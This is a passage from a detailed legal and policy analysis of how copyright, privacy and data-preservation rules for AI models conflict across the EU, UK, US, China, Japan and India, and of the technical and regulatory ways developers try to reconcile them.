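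The code could avoid part of the dispute, since companies can agree to do more than the law requires. In the 2024 post, Quintais called the first draft's approach "voluntary extraterritoriality" and thought it more promising than relying on the recital. The third draft no longer referred to training abroad, and he found that its measures could be read as either covering such training or not.

Politicians and lobbyists want opposing changes. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that Quintais suggested deleting the recital on the same day that creative organisations called for stronger safeguards. According to the conference presentation *Copyright and wrong*, a European Parliament report led by Axel Voss calls for compliance to depend on placing a model on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

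### The Advocate General on training outside the Union

*Like Company v Google* brought this question to the Court of Justice. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes a hearing at which Szpunar asked where the training had taken place and Google answered that Hungarian law could not apply.

Szpunar's opinion separately addresses whether EU law "can confer protection against acts of LLM training carried out outside" the Union. This passage is in the hypothetical part of the opinion, and the Court of Justice of the European Union left the issue out of its summary of his conclusions. If the judges follow his advice and decline to answer the training questions, their ruling won't settle the issue.

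Szpunar is more definite about the chatbot's answers. He concludes that the EU's right for press publishers may regulate Gemini's use of their articles without violating the principle of territoriality. A publisher could therefore have a claim over an answer in Hungary even if it had none over the training.

### Does the Getty ruling invite offshore training?

British law has no equivalent of recital 106. Getty Images dropped its claim over Stability AI's training, which took place entirely outside the UK according to the legal directory Chambers. It then lost its claim over importing the model.

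The British music industry argues that applying the law of the country where training takes place invites developers to train offshore. A company that copied "Lanterns on the Weir" in London without a licence would infringe copyright, but it could do the same in Singapore and then sell access to the model in London. British songwriters would face the same competition from AI-generated music, and companies that paid for licences to train in Britain would be at a disadvantage.

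Developers reply that this is how territorial copyright is supposed to work. Each country decides what people may copy on its own soil, and a model made lawfully in Singapore or the US, they argue, shouldn't become unlawful when it is used elsewhere. They also say that Britain's strict rules push training abroad, and that extending those rules to foreign models would also discourage companies from offering the models in Britain.

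Both sides accept that the present law gives developers a reason to train elsewhere. The developers' point about sovereignty is a good answer to a claim that foreign training infringes British copyright, but a weaker one to a condition on selling the model in Britain, since countries routinely regulate what enters their markets. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted for such a condition, in an amendment from the film-maker Beeban Kidron with wording much like recital 106. The government had it removed in the House of Commons.

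Getty's appeal could change the position without new legislation. The trial judge gave permission to appeal in December 2025 and thought the appeal had a real prospect of success. According to Chambers, she also had the final order state that the court had never ruled on the abandoned training claims, which leaves them open for a future case.

Getty's claim is about importing an infringing copy, so it covers a company that brings the weights into the UK. Even if Getty wins, a developer might avoid British law by keeping its weights on American servers and sending only answers to British users, because it may not be importing anything.

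## Can one model obey all of these rules at once?

Instead of arranging its servers around each country's law, a developer could follow the strictest rules everywhere. It would license every work it trains on, as Australian law requires, remove information about anyone with a valid claim in Europe or China, and block answers that any one country forbids. Japan lets developers train on "Lanterns on the Weir", but doesn't require them to train on the song or keep it. The strictest policy should therefore be lawful everywhere, unless some country requires what another forbids.

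### What counts as a true conflict

The US Supreme Court applied this test in 1993. American states had accused London reinsurers of conspiring to restrict the insurance available in the US, and the reinsurers replied that British law allowed their conduct. According to LexPlug's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*, the majority held that a "true conflict" exists only if a company can't comply with both countries' laws. British law didn't require the reinsurers to act as they did, so the American case could go ahead. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that courts should also consider factors such as where the conduct took place and how strong each country's interest was.

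That was an antitrust case, and courts outside the US don't have to use its test. But under that test, few of the differences between countries' rules are contradictions. The First Amendment may stop the US government from making a developer delete Ines Falkmar's fraud conviction, but it doesn't require the developer to mention the conviction. Singapore overrides contracts that forbid copying for data analysis, but it doesn't require anyone to copy anything. A developer that hid the conviction worldwide would probably break none of these laws.

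Under Scalia's approach a court could weigh the loss to American users, while under the majority's it wouldn't count.

A counterexample needs a law or court order that requires a developer to keep something or say something. The best one so far comes from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The Times and other publishers suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were deleting the evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep every log, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that privacy laws around the world gave people the right to have their data deleted. By May it still hadn't said whether it would preserve those chats. On 13 May Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user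 asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them for users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and for most business customers using its programming interface. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their data at all. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, OpenAI obeyed immediately but took more than three weeks to tell users.

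District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* (Belanger, 2025) reports that he also pointed to OpenAI's user agreement, which allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings. The digital rights group EFF replied that the court had no reasonable basis for thinking the deleted chats would yield evidence. Jay Edelson, a privacy lawyer, told Belanger that leaving out enterprise customers protected big businesses while exposing ordinary people.

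The parties then agreed to end the order, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to keep new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to store what it had already set aside, except for logs of requests from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK.

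Accounts linked to a list of website domains are an exception. OpenAI must keep these accounts' logs wherever the requests come from. The list includes British and Spanish domains such as liverpooldigest.co.uk and tramitesenandalucia.es.

The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. In January 2026 Stein affirmed an order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang had considered sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the material. OpenAI complied, and the lawsuit continues.

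### Did American and European law really collide?

Campbell (2026) argues that the order directly conflicted with the GDPR. Article 5 bars companies from keeping identifiable data longer than their purpose requires, and OpenAI hadn't collected Europeans' chats to prepare for a lawsuit. But Article 17 has an exception for data needed for legal claims, and it doesn't require those claims to be in a European court.

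That exception covers only what is necessary. If a man in Lille used ChatGPT to read a Times article for free, the publishers might need that chat but not his chat about his marriage, and the order covered both. OpenAI also couldn't rely on the GDPR's exception for legal duties, which recognises only duties under EU or member states' law. For most of the chats that Europeans had deleted, the two laws therefore probably conflicted in the strict sense between May and September 2025. The October agreement ended most of that conflict without a ruling on it. OpenAI can more easily justify complying with the remaining duty, since the publishers picked out particular accounts.

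*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. Companies can also avoid conflicts by storing less data. A University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* doubted that a company that really cared about privacy would collect so much data. That is a fair point about old chats, but a chatbot that shows users their past conversations has to store them somewhere.

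### Other duties to keep records or give answers

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Under China's 2025 rules on labelling AI content, a provider that gives a user content without a visible label must keep a record of doing so for six months. These duties are consistent with Chinese privacy law, which lets a company store data until a legal retention period ends. They can conflict with the GDPR, because a Chinese legal duty doesn't excuse a company from erasing a European's data. A company can avoid most of this conflict by running its European service separately, or by logging technical events without the text of the chats.

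The EU's AI Act requires a foreign provider's EU representative to keep a general-purpose model's documentation for ten years after the model enters the market. That documentation needn't mention Odile Marrenby. The Act will also require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but EU data protection law takes precedence over that rule.

A duty to preserve evidence could extend to a model's weights. Suppose a European regulator ordered a developer to erase a model trained on stolen medical records, while an American court ordered the developer to keep it for a trial. The developer couldn't obey both orders literally. A sealed copy that only the court's experts could use would probably fall within the GDPR's exception for legal claims, if the regulator agreed.

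Most laws about named people require developers to withhold information. Courts in several countries can also order a company to publish a correction, but it can usually do so without changing the model's other answers. China comes closest to imposing a general duty to answer. A 2024 technical document, the forerunner of its national standard on generative AI, includes a test in which a model may refuse at most 5% of a set of acceptable questions, including some about national heroes and martyrs. A developer that blocked every personal name might fail that test, but the GDPR wouldn't require it to erase data about those heroes and martyrs, because the regulation doesn't protect the dead.

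None of these duties requires a developer to keep song lyrics or facts about living people in the weights of a model it offers to the public. The clearest true conflict is over chat logs.

### Finding the data and proving it has gone

Even when the rules don't truly conflict, a developer may be unable to do what the strictest one requires. The developer has to find the data, remove it, show that it has been removed, and meet the deadline.

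A simple search for a name is fairly easy. A corpus of 14 trillion tokens takes up about 56 terabytes at four bytes per token. At ten gigabytes a second, searching all of it for "Marrenby" would take roughly an hour and a half. Deciding which results concern the right person takes longer, and the search would miss a page that refers to the person only as "the Lyon baker".

How well OpenAI can search its own data is now in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that on 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish the company for allegedly spending two years concealing tools that could find their articles in training data and ChatGPT outputs. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI in a high-stakes*, report the publishers' claim that an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted the company's earlier statements.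 If the accusations are true, OpenAI would struggle to tell Marrenby that it can't search the corpus for her, but finding a document doesn't show how much of it the weights have retained.

Proving that the model no longer reveals something is partly a matter of statistics. Suppose the developer wants to show that the chance of the bankruptcy appearing in answer to a particular question is below one in 10,000. It asks the question *n* times and never sees the bankruptcy. It can be 95% confident once

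0.9999ⁿ < 0.05

which takes about 30,000 answers. That is cheap for a developer, but the result applies only to that question and that version of the model. Someone could word the question differently, or train the model a little further and bring the information back.

Deadlines add to the difficulty. A developer has at most three months to respond in the EU and 90 days in California. Under Chinese law it should handle requests promptly, and Japanese law requires it to act without delay once a request is found to be justified. A developer can usually delete a document or add a filter in that time. Whether it can retrain the model in time depends on the model's size and on whether other people's requests arrive during retraining.

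### Weights that people have already downloaded

A developer that has published a model's weights can't change the copies on other people's computers. It can take down the file, publish a corrected version and ask users to delete the old one, but users can ignore the request. They can also remove any filter that came with the model.

Glyn Moody, a technology writer, argues in one of Techdirt's *Ai act stories* that EU copyright law was based on the assumption that a few large platforms would control most sharing. Many recent Chinese models have downloadable weights, and some models now run on a laptop or a phone. Moody quotes the copyright blog The IPKat as saying that people who run a model locally don't share their data with the AI company. The developer therefore doesn't see their questions and may never learn that the model has named Marrenby.

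Under the GDPR, the developer often wouldn't have to tell people who downloaded the model anonymously about an erasure, because it couldn't trace them. Marrenby could send a separate request to a company that runs its own copy, but the GDPR doesn't apply to someone who uses the model for purely personal purposes. The developer might therefore meet all its remaining legal duties while thousands of people could still ask the model about Marrenby's bankruptcy.

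Copyright law leaves a similar gap. If the weights count as a copy of the song, the songwriter can act against the developer and the site that hosts the file, but has no realistic way to find everyone who downloaded it. Developers of open models therefore need to clean the training data and test for memorisation before release, because they can't reliably fix the problem afterwards.

### One baker and one song in four places

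Suppose a company trained a model with 70 billion weights on 14 trillion tokens in Osaka, where it also copied all the material for the corpus. It hasn't published the weights. It lawfully runs a chatbot based on the model from servers in Frankfurt, Los Angeles, Shanghai and Osaka, each with its own retrieval index.

Marrenby lives in each place in turn. The local newspaper report and court notice are in the corpus and the index, and the chatbot mentions her bankruptcy when someone asks about her. She has also told the chatbot about an illness. In the EU, her objection succeeds. In China, she refuses further use of public information about her, and the company has no other legal basis for using it. No court has ordered the company to keep her chats.

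| Place | EU | California | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Delete both documents | Nothing, because they are public | Delete both documents | Probably nothing |
| Weights | Remove her data; under CNIL's guidance, a filter may do if retraining is disproportionate | Nothing about the bankruptcy | Delete, or stop handling her data; a filter may be enough | Probably nothing |
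| Retrieval index | Delete both documents | Nothing | Delete both documents | Probably nothing, unless the index is organised by person |
| Her own chats | Delete | Delete what she said about her illness | Delete | Erase once the company no longer needs them |
| Output | Stop mentioning the bankruptcy | Nothing | Stop mentioning the bankruptcy | Possibly stop, under civil privacy law |

The songwriter hasn't licensed her lyrics to anyone in the four places. The model gives the exact chorus in one of 100 answers to a simple request for it, and the chatbot can also retrieve pages that contain the full lyrics.

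| Place | EU | California | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus in Osaka | Nothing, because the copying happened in Japan | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing, for the same reason | Nothing, if the company didn't intend people to enjoy the lyrics |
| Weights | License or remove the chorus, if other courts follow Munich | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably nothing |
| Retrieval index | License or delete the pages if the chatbot shows the lyrics | Depends on fair use | Probably license or delete the pages | License or delete the pages if the chatbot shows substantial parts |
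| Conversation logs | Probably nothing | Keep relevant logs if she sues | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Output | License or block the chorus | License or block it, unless fair use applies | License or block it | License or block it |

To estimate the cost of retraining, engineers often assume six calculations per weight per token:

6 × 70 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ calculations

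If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the job takes about 4.1 million chip-hours, which costs roughly $8 million at $2 an hour. With 8,000 chips it takes three weeks, and the company might then need two months to turn the new model into a chatbot and test its safety. A job of 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $140 million at the same chip speed and hourly price.

| Place | Can the company do what the strictest rule asks? | Cost under these assumptions |
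|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Yes, for the pages it can find | A short search, plus staff time to check the results |
| Weights | Only retraining is certain, and only if no other page holds the same material | About $8 million and nearly three months |
| Retrieval index | Yes | Small |
| Conversation logs | Yes, unless a court orders otherwise | Small |
| Output | Mostly, though filters can fail | Small for each request, plus some harmless answers blocked by mistake |

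One retrained model could serve all four places, so the company wouldn't have to pay for four. It would have just enough time to meet the longest European and Californian deadlines if it started retraining on the day a request arrived, but a request made a week later would come too late to be included. Retraining every three months would cost about $33 million a year in computing. If 4,000 people made valid requests that year, the cost would be about $8,200 per person.

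In Marrenby's case, the company could delete the documents and chats everywhere, filter its answers now and leave her out of the next model. That would probably meet the rules in all four places, if the Chinese authorities accept a filter in the meantime. But Californians would lose access to a public fact through this chatbot.

The song is harder to deal with if other courts follow the Munich court, because a filter wouldn't be enough. A licence for one song would almost certainly cost less than $8 million, and it would let the company keep the model. But the same model has probably memorised many other works, and each owner could refuse to license theirs. Moving the weights from Frankfurt to Osaka might not help, since the Munich court also held Suno liable for offering its model to the public. Without a licence for every memorised work, the company would need a large model that memorises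 no protected work, and nobody has yet shown how to train one.

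## Which ways of reconciling the rules are being tried?

No one can yet train a large model that memorises nothing, so developers need other ways to deal with complaints from people like Odile Marrenby, Ines Falkmar and the songwriter. Most leave an existing model's weights unchanged and control what users see. Some clean the data for the next model, or keep a model out of countries whose rules they find too risky. Governments and standards bodies are also trying to agree on common opt-out signals and ways to pay creators.

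### Filtering a person out of the answers

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes how people, with or without an account, can ask the company to stop certain information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. Marrenby would send proof of identity, her reasons for wanting her bankruptcy removed, and links to chats that mention it. OpenAI would then weigh factors such as her role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, whether it came from an official source, and how it affects her.

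These factors are close to those the EU's Court of Justice applies to search engines. Marrenby has a good chance of getting mentions of her bankruptcy removed, since it is old and she has no public role. Falkmar would probably fail to get mentions of her fine removed, because voters have an interest in a candidate's fraud conviction. She could have more success removing the invented prison term if she sent the court's judgment, but OpenAI says it can't investigate disputed facts itself.

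OpenAI promises to keep the information out of ChatGPT's answers but does not promise to change the model's weights. CNIL accepts roughly this when retraining would be disproportionate. This approach would not satisfy the Munich court in the songwriter's case.

The crudest filter stops an answer when a particular name appears. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, and asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards also failed. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. The company soon fixed that, but The Independent found that several other names still triggered the error.

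Some of the other blocks had likely explanations. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI blocked Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, in response to his GDPR request. Nobody outside OpenAI established which David Mayer the tool had flagged. Many users suspected the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, but ZME Science quotes his denial and notes that ChatGPT would discuss him as "David de Rothschild".

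A block like this affects everyone with the same name. A David Mayer looking for work couldn't use ChatGPT to improve his CV, and a teacher couldn't have it sort a class list that included the name. A block can also draw attention to the person, because users who see a chatbot refuse a name may guess that the person complained. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, also showed that a picture containing a barely visible "David Mayer" could make ChatGPT end a chat. A website could presumably have used the name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

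Marrenby's name is rare, so blocking it would affect few other people. But a block would hide things she wanted customers to know, such as the address of a new bakery, and it would miss questions that describe her without naming her. A narrower filter would stop only answers that connect her with the bankruptcy. It would have to judge what a sentence means, so it would probably make more mistakes than a search for a name. OpenAI's current offer to remove "certain personal information" suggests that it now has narrower methods than the block it described in noyb's Austrian case, though the company doesn't explain them.

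### Looking facts up instead of storing them

A developer can also keep risky material out of the weights and let the model retrieve it when needed. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues built a small model called SILO this way, training its weights only on text that was out of copyright or permissively licensed and putting other material, such as recent books and news, in a separate store. Adding the store closed about 90% of the gap between SILO and a model trained on a much broader corpus in predicting unfamiliar kinds of text. If an author objected, the operator could delete their book from the store without changing the weights.

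SILO had only 1.3 billion weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a leading chatbot built the same way would work as well. Commercial developers usually add retrieval to a model already trained on a very broad corpus. A web search can then correct the model's mistakes without changing its weights, as in noyb's Norwegian case.

Retrieval helps most with protecting reputations, because the operator can compare an answer with its source. It makes erasure easier only for facts that aren't also stored in the model's weights. It mostly moves the copyright problem from training to output, since a chatbot that shows users the songwriter's lyrics from an index may need a licence even in Japan.

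### Cleaning the data for the next model

OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* describes safeguards at every stage from pre-training onwards, and promotes Privacy Filter, a tool for detecting personal information. Such tools can find phone numbers and email addresses fairly easily because they have a recognisable form, and a model rarely needs them. Removing every name would be much harder to justify, since the model would then be of little use for questions about history or politics. A sentence about Marrenby's bankruptcy would therefore probably stay in the training data unless she asked the developer to remove it.

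If a developer uses one corpus for all its markets, any opt-out it respects applies worldwide. The Swiss model Apertus, which two universities and a supercomputing centre released in September 2025, went unusually far in respecting opt-outs. Its developers removed the pages of websites that had blocked AI crawlers by early 2025, even pages copied years earlier. They also removed some personal information and, to limit memorisation, did not train the model to predict every token. In their tests the model rarely reproduced texts word for word, although this doesn't prove that it memorised nothing.

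Because anyone can download Apertus, its developers also planned to publish a filter file that reflected people's deletion requests, and advised users to install an updated version every six months. This is a sensible way to handle requests that arrive after a model's release, but nobody can make users install the file. Apertus was also less capable than the best models of its time, though its smaller budget may explain more of the gap than its cleaner data does.

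OpenAI doesn't limit its removal form to Europeans, so it may apply one policy to everyone. A single policy is simpler than tracking each user's country, but it keeps some true and lawful information from American readers.

### Regional versions and withheld releases

A developer can avoid that loss by running the same weights everywhere with different filters. The service estimates a user's country from their internet address and hides Marrenby's bankruptcy only in the EU, much as Google does with delisted pages. This costs little, but users can disguise their location. Filtering also does not help if the weights themselves are an infringing copy on a German server.

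Meta has kept some models out of the EU. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, it did not license the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies based mainly there. People in the EU could still use other companies' products that contained these models, and the restriction did not cover the text-only versions. Meta excluded the EU again from the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025.

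Meta also delayed the European launch of its chatbot, Meta AI, after the Irish data protection authority asked it in June 2024 to postpone training on Europeans' posts. A text-only version arrived in the EU in March 2025.

The licence exclusion protects Meta better than it protects Europeans. It helps Meta argue that it didn't offer those models in the EU, though the company's Irish subsidiary could still bring some of its processing under the GDPR. The exclusion doesn't change the weights, so anyone in Chicago could still ask about a baker in Lyon. Nor can it physically stop people in Lyon from downloading them, so the researchers and companies that obey the terms lose the most.

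A short delay can benefit users. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023, after Ireland's data protection authority said it hadn't received enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard there a month later with clearer explanations and more user controls.

### Shared opt-out signals

A robots.txt file specifies which pages a bot may fetch, but not what the bot's owner may do with them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, wants websites to be able to specify that too. A website would attach a short machine-readable label to its pages, for example to refuse AI training. One IETF document defines the vocabulary for these labels, and another defines how to attach them.

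Progress has been slow. The working group's deadline moved from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the history page of the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (October 2025) described a debate over whether the labels should refer to the data a company puts into a system or to what the system produces. By March 2026 the group had removed the disputed terms on search and AI output, according to the IETF. At a meeting that month, one participant complained that the group made little progress between its special sessions (IETF minutes, 2026). By July, the IETF draft on attaching labels had expired. Keller and Thomson's new draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary*, published in August 2026, carried a notice that its contents did not reflect the group's consensus.

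Even a finished standard would only be a way to express a preference, because the group's charter leaves enforcement, auditing and registries to others. The EU's AI Act could provide enforcement, since it requires developers to respect valid opt-outs. The European Commission therefore wants a list of opt-out signals that developers must recognise. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* reports that the Commission plans to review this list at least every two years.

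The Commission hoped to agree on the list after two workshops. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, says that the June workshop ended in disagreement and that the Commission delayed the next one. Writing on a blog run by the technology trade association CCIA, he complains that the Commission excluded such associations from the workshops. He considers none of the seven proposed methods fit for purpose. These include TDMRep, which French publishers developed, and labels embedded in files. People can alter or remove these labels when they copy a file, and the labels can't reliably show who owns the work.

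His technical objection is sound, but creators can use it too, because an opt-out that disappears when someone copies the file gives the songwriter little protection.

A registry could help the songwriter with copies of her lyrics that she doesn't control. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* explains a feasibility study of such a registry, which the Commission published in 2026. The songwriter would use software to compute a code, or fingerprint, from her lyrics and enter it in the registry with her opt-out. A developer would compute codes for the material it collected and check them against the registry. Because the code is computed from the content, it should still match if the file is renamed, converted to another format or slightly edited. If the songwriter changed her mind, she would only have to update one entry.

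The method works best for near-identical copies. A page that places the lyrics among advertisements and comments might produce a very different code unless the developer extracted the lyrics first. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the registry wouldn't determine who owns a work, so it would need a way to deal with false entries. An entry made after training wouldn't change the model's weights.

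Many creators object to having to opt out at all. When the UK government proposed an opt-out system, individual creators and small businesses said they couldn't manage opt-outs for every platform and every copy of their work. A compulsory registry could also conflict with the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which bars countries from requiring formalities such as registration before they protect foreign works. The EU's registry would be optional, and the Commission had not decided whether to build it when it published the study. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, supports both a registry and a common standard in its October submission, *Key Issues* (2026).

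Creators also need to know whether developers obeyed their opt-outs. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says the summary should list the top 10% of scraped domains, with a lower requirement for small companies. The songwriter's website would probably not be on that list. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about particular domains, but this is voluntary.

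Publishers have a separate concern about AI search, because they may want search traffic without having their articles turned into answers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the Commission sent them a questionnaire about Google's opt-out for AI search, due by 28 August.

### Payment in place of permission

In *One Nation, One License, One Payment* (2025), a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a licence that would not let copyright owners opt out of AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed and would pay royalties under rules set by law, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. A single non-profit body would collect the royalties for all copyright owners,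 including non-members.

This would spare developers from finding and negotiating with millions of owners, and the songwriter could be paid without suing anyone. Indian news publishers object that they would lose the right to decide who uses their work. Storyboard18's *Publishers oppose DPIIT's AI licensing paper* also reports their complaint that nobody can practically withdraw an article once it is in a training dataset. Asianet Newsable's *India's creative sector meets EAC-PM on AI copyright at NITI Aayog* reports that 16 media and entertainment associations want voluntary licences instead.

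Small creators might also get little of the money. The lawyer Rahul Matthan, cited by the Indian policy institute Takshashila (2026), expects much of it to end up in a "black box" from which most individual artists can't claim a share. Even an equal split might not pay much. If developers owed $100 million a year and ten million people had a claim, each would get $10 before administrative costs.

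Developers have different objections. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented from the committee's proposal, preferring a text and data mining exception with an opt-out. Biga, in his Meta-funded study, warns that compulsory early fees could prevent profitable products from emerging and leave creators with no revenue to share. This argument is stronger for start-ups than for companies that already earn billions from AI, so a royalty based on revenue could partly address this concern.

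The proposal has stalled. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee hadn't produced a second paper due in February. IP Helpdesk's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI’s Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) describes an interim ruling in July that OpenAI had not infringed copyright by training on a news agency's articles. If the final judgment agrees, developers will ask why they should pay for something the law already allows. An Indian licence would also be of limited use for a model used worldwide, because it couldn't authorise a copy on a server in Frankfurt.

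Voluntary collective licences let owners choose whether to license their work. In 2024 GEMA presented a licence for music generators that would give its members 30% of the provider's net income. STIM, its Swedish counterpart, launched one in 2025 that requires developers to use software that traces the music behind an output. The Nordic countries also have extended collective licences, which let an organisation license the works of non-members who haven't opted out. *Licensing works for AI* (2026) considers whether Nordic organisations' AI licences comply with the EU directive on collective rights management.

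If GEMA's licence covered the weights as well as the training, it could solve the Munich problem, though only for the works GEMA represents.

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for more voluntary licensing, greater transparency and fair payment for rightholders. Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) called this a permanent solution. The European Commission replied that it was reviewing the 2019 copyright directive and would look into new measures to make licensing easier, but it didn't commit to a compulsory scheme. Creative Commons prefers a levy that would pay into a fund for open information, without giving individual owners a right to payment. That would be easier to administer, but a songwriter might get nothing from it.

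### Remedies, joint statements and suspensions

Data protection authorities increasingly adjust their demands to what a developer can do. CNIL and South Korea's regulator, the PIPC, sometimes accept a filter when changing the model is disproportionate or infeasible. But in May 2024 a task force of European authorities looking into ChatGPT warned that a company can't use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR. These positions are compatible if the developer must protect the person in another way. If no other way works, an authority could still restrict the service.

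The authorities have also issued joint statements. In August 2023 twelve of them, including those of the UK, Canada and Australia, reminded companies that privacy law usually applies to personal data on public websites. In an October 2024 follow-up, sixteen added that companies must also obey privacy law when they train AI on scraped data. These statements create no new duties and don't settle whether a person can have data removed from a model's weights.

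Regulators coordinated much less over DeepSeek's chatbot. Italy's Garante asked the company what data it collected and whether it used them for training, then blocked the service. In June 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner instead reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent Germans' data to China unlawfully.

DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 on the PIPC's recommendation. People who already had the app could keep using it. The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, without consent. DeepSeek stopped those transfers and gave users a way to refuse training on their prompts. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

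The Korean suspension achieved more for users because the company wanted to return to the market and the PIPC asked for changes that DeepSeek could make quickly. Neither the PIPC nor the Garante made DeepSeek alter its models' weights.

### Is a treaty in prospect?

No treaty that would settle these conflicts appears close. The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and its signatories include the EU, the UK, the US and Japan. It requires countries to protect privacy and provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights, but lets them decide how. A country could comply whether or not it let Marrenby demand a change to a model's weights.

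The Berne Convention sets minimum standards for copyright and limits exceptions through the three-step test, but it doesn't make Germany accept Singapore's exception for training. A treaty that did would require Germany to weaken its authors' protection, while extending the EU's opt-out to Singapore by treaty would mean narrowing a rule Singapore adopted to attract developers.

The EU and Japan have recognized each other's data protection as adequate since 2019, which makes it easier for companies to send personal data between them. But a French order to erase Marrenby's data doesn't automatically bind a company in Osaka. Shared technical signals for opting out seem more achievable than shared laws, because a developer can respect an opt-out even if its government doesn't require it to.

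The table compares the approaches, assuming that each works as intended.

| Approach | Erasure | Copyright | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | May be enough if retraining is disproportionate | Covers answers, but not a copy in the weights | Can stop a false claim if it catches different wordings |
| Name block | Hides the data, along with namesakes and unrelated facts | Little use | Stops false claims and true ones |
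| Retrieval | Lets the operator delete facts that aren't also in the weights | Still needs a licence or exception | Helps the operator check and correct answers |
| Cleaning the next corpus | Covers future models, but not facts on pages the developer missed | Reduces copying and memorisation in future models | Doesn't prevent invented claims |
| Regional filter | Can meet a duty limited to that region | Covers answers there, but not a copy in the weights | Covers that region, though a court may order more |
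| Withheld release | Reduces the developer's legal exposure but removes nothing | Same | Reduces the spread of false claims there |
| Strictest policy everywhere | Can meet every country's rule if removal is feasible | Requires a licence for every protected work | Removes some lawful statements too |
| Opt-out standard or registry | Not designed for personal data | Covers future training only | No effect |
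| Compulsory or collective licence | No effect | Covers the uses and countries in its terms | No effect |
| Suspended service | Stops that service's processing but doesn't clean the weights | Not its usual purpose | Stops that service's answers there |
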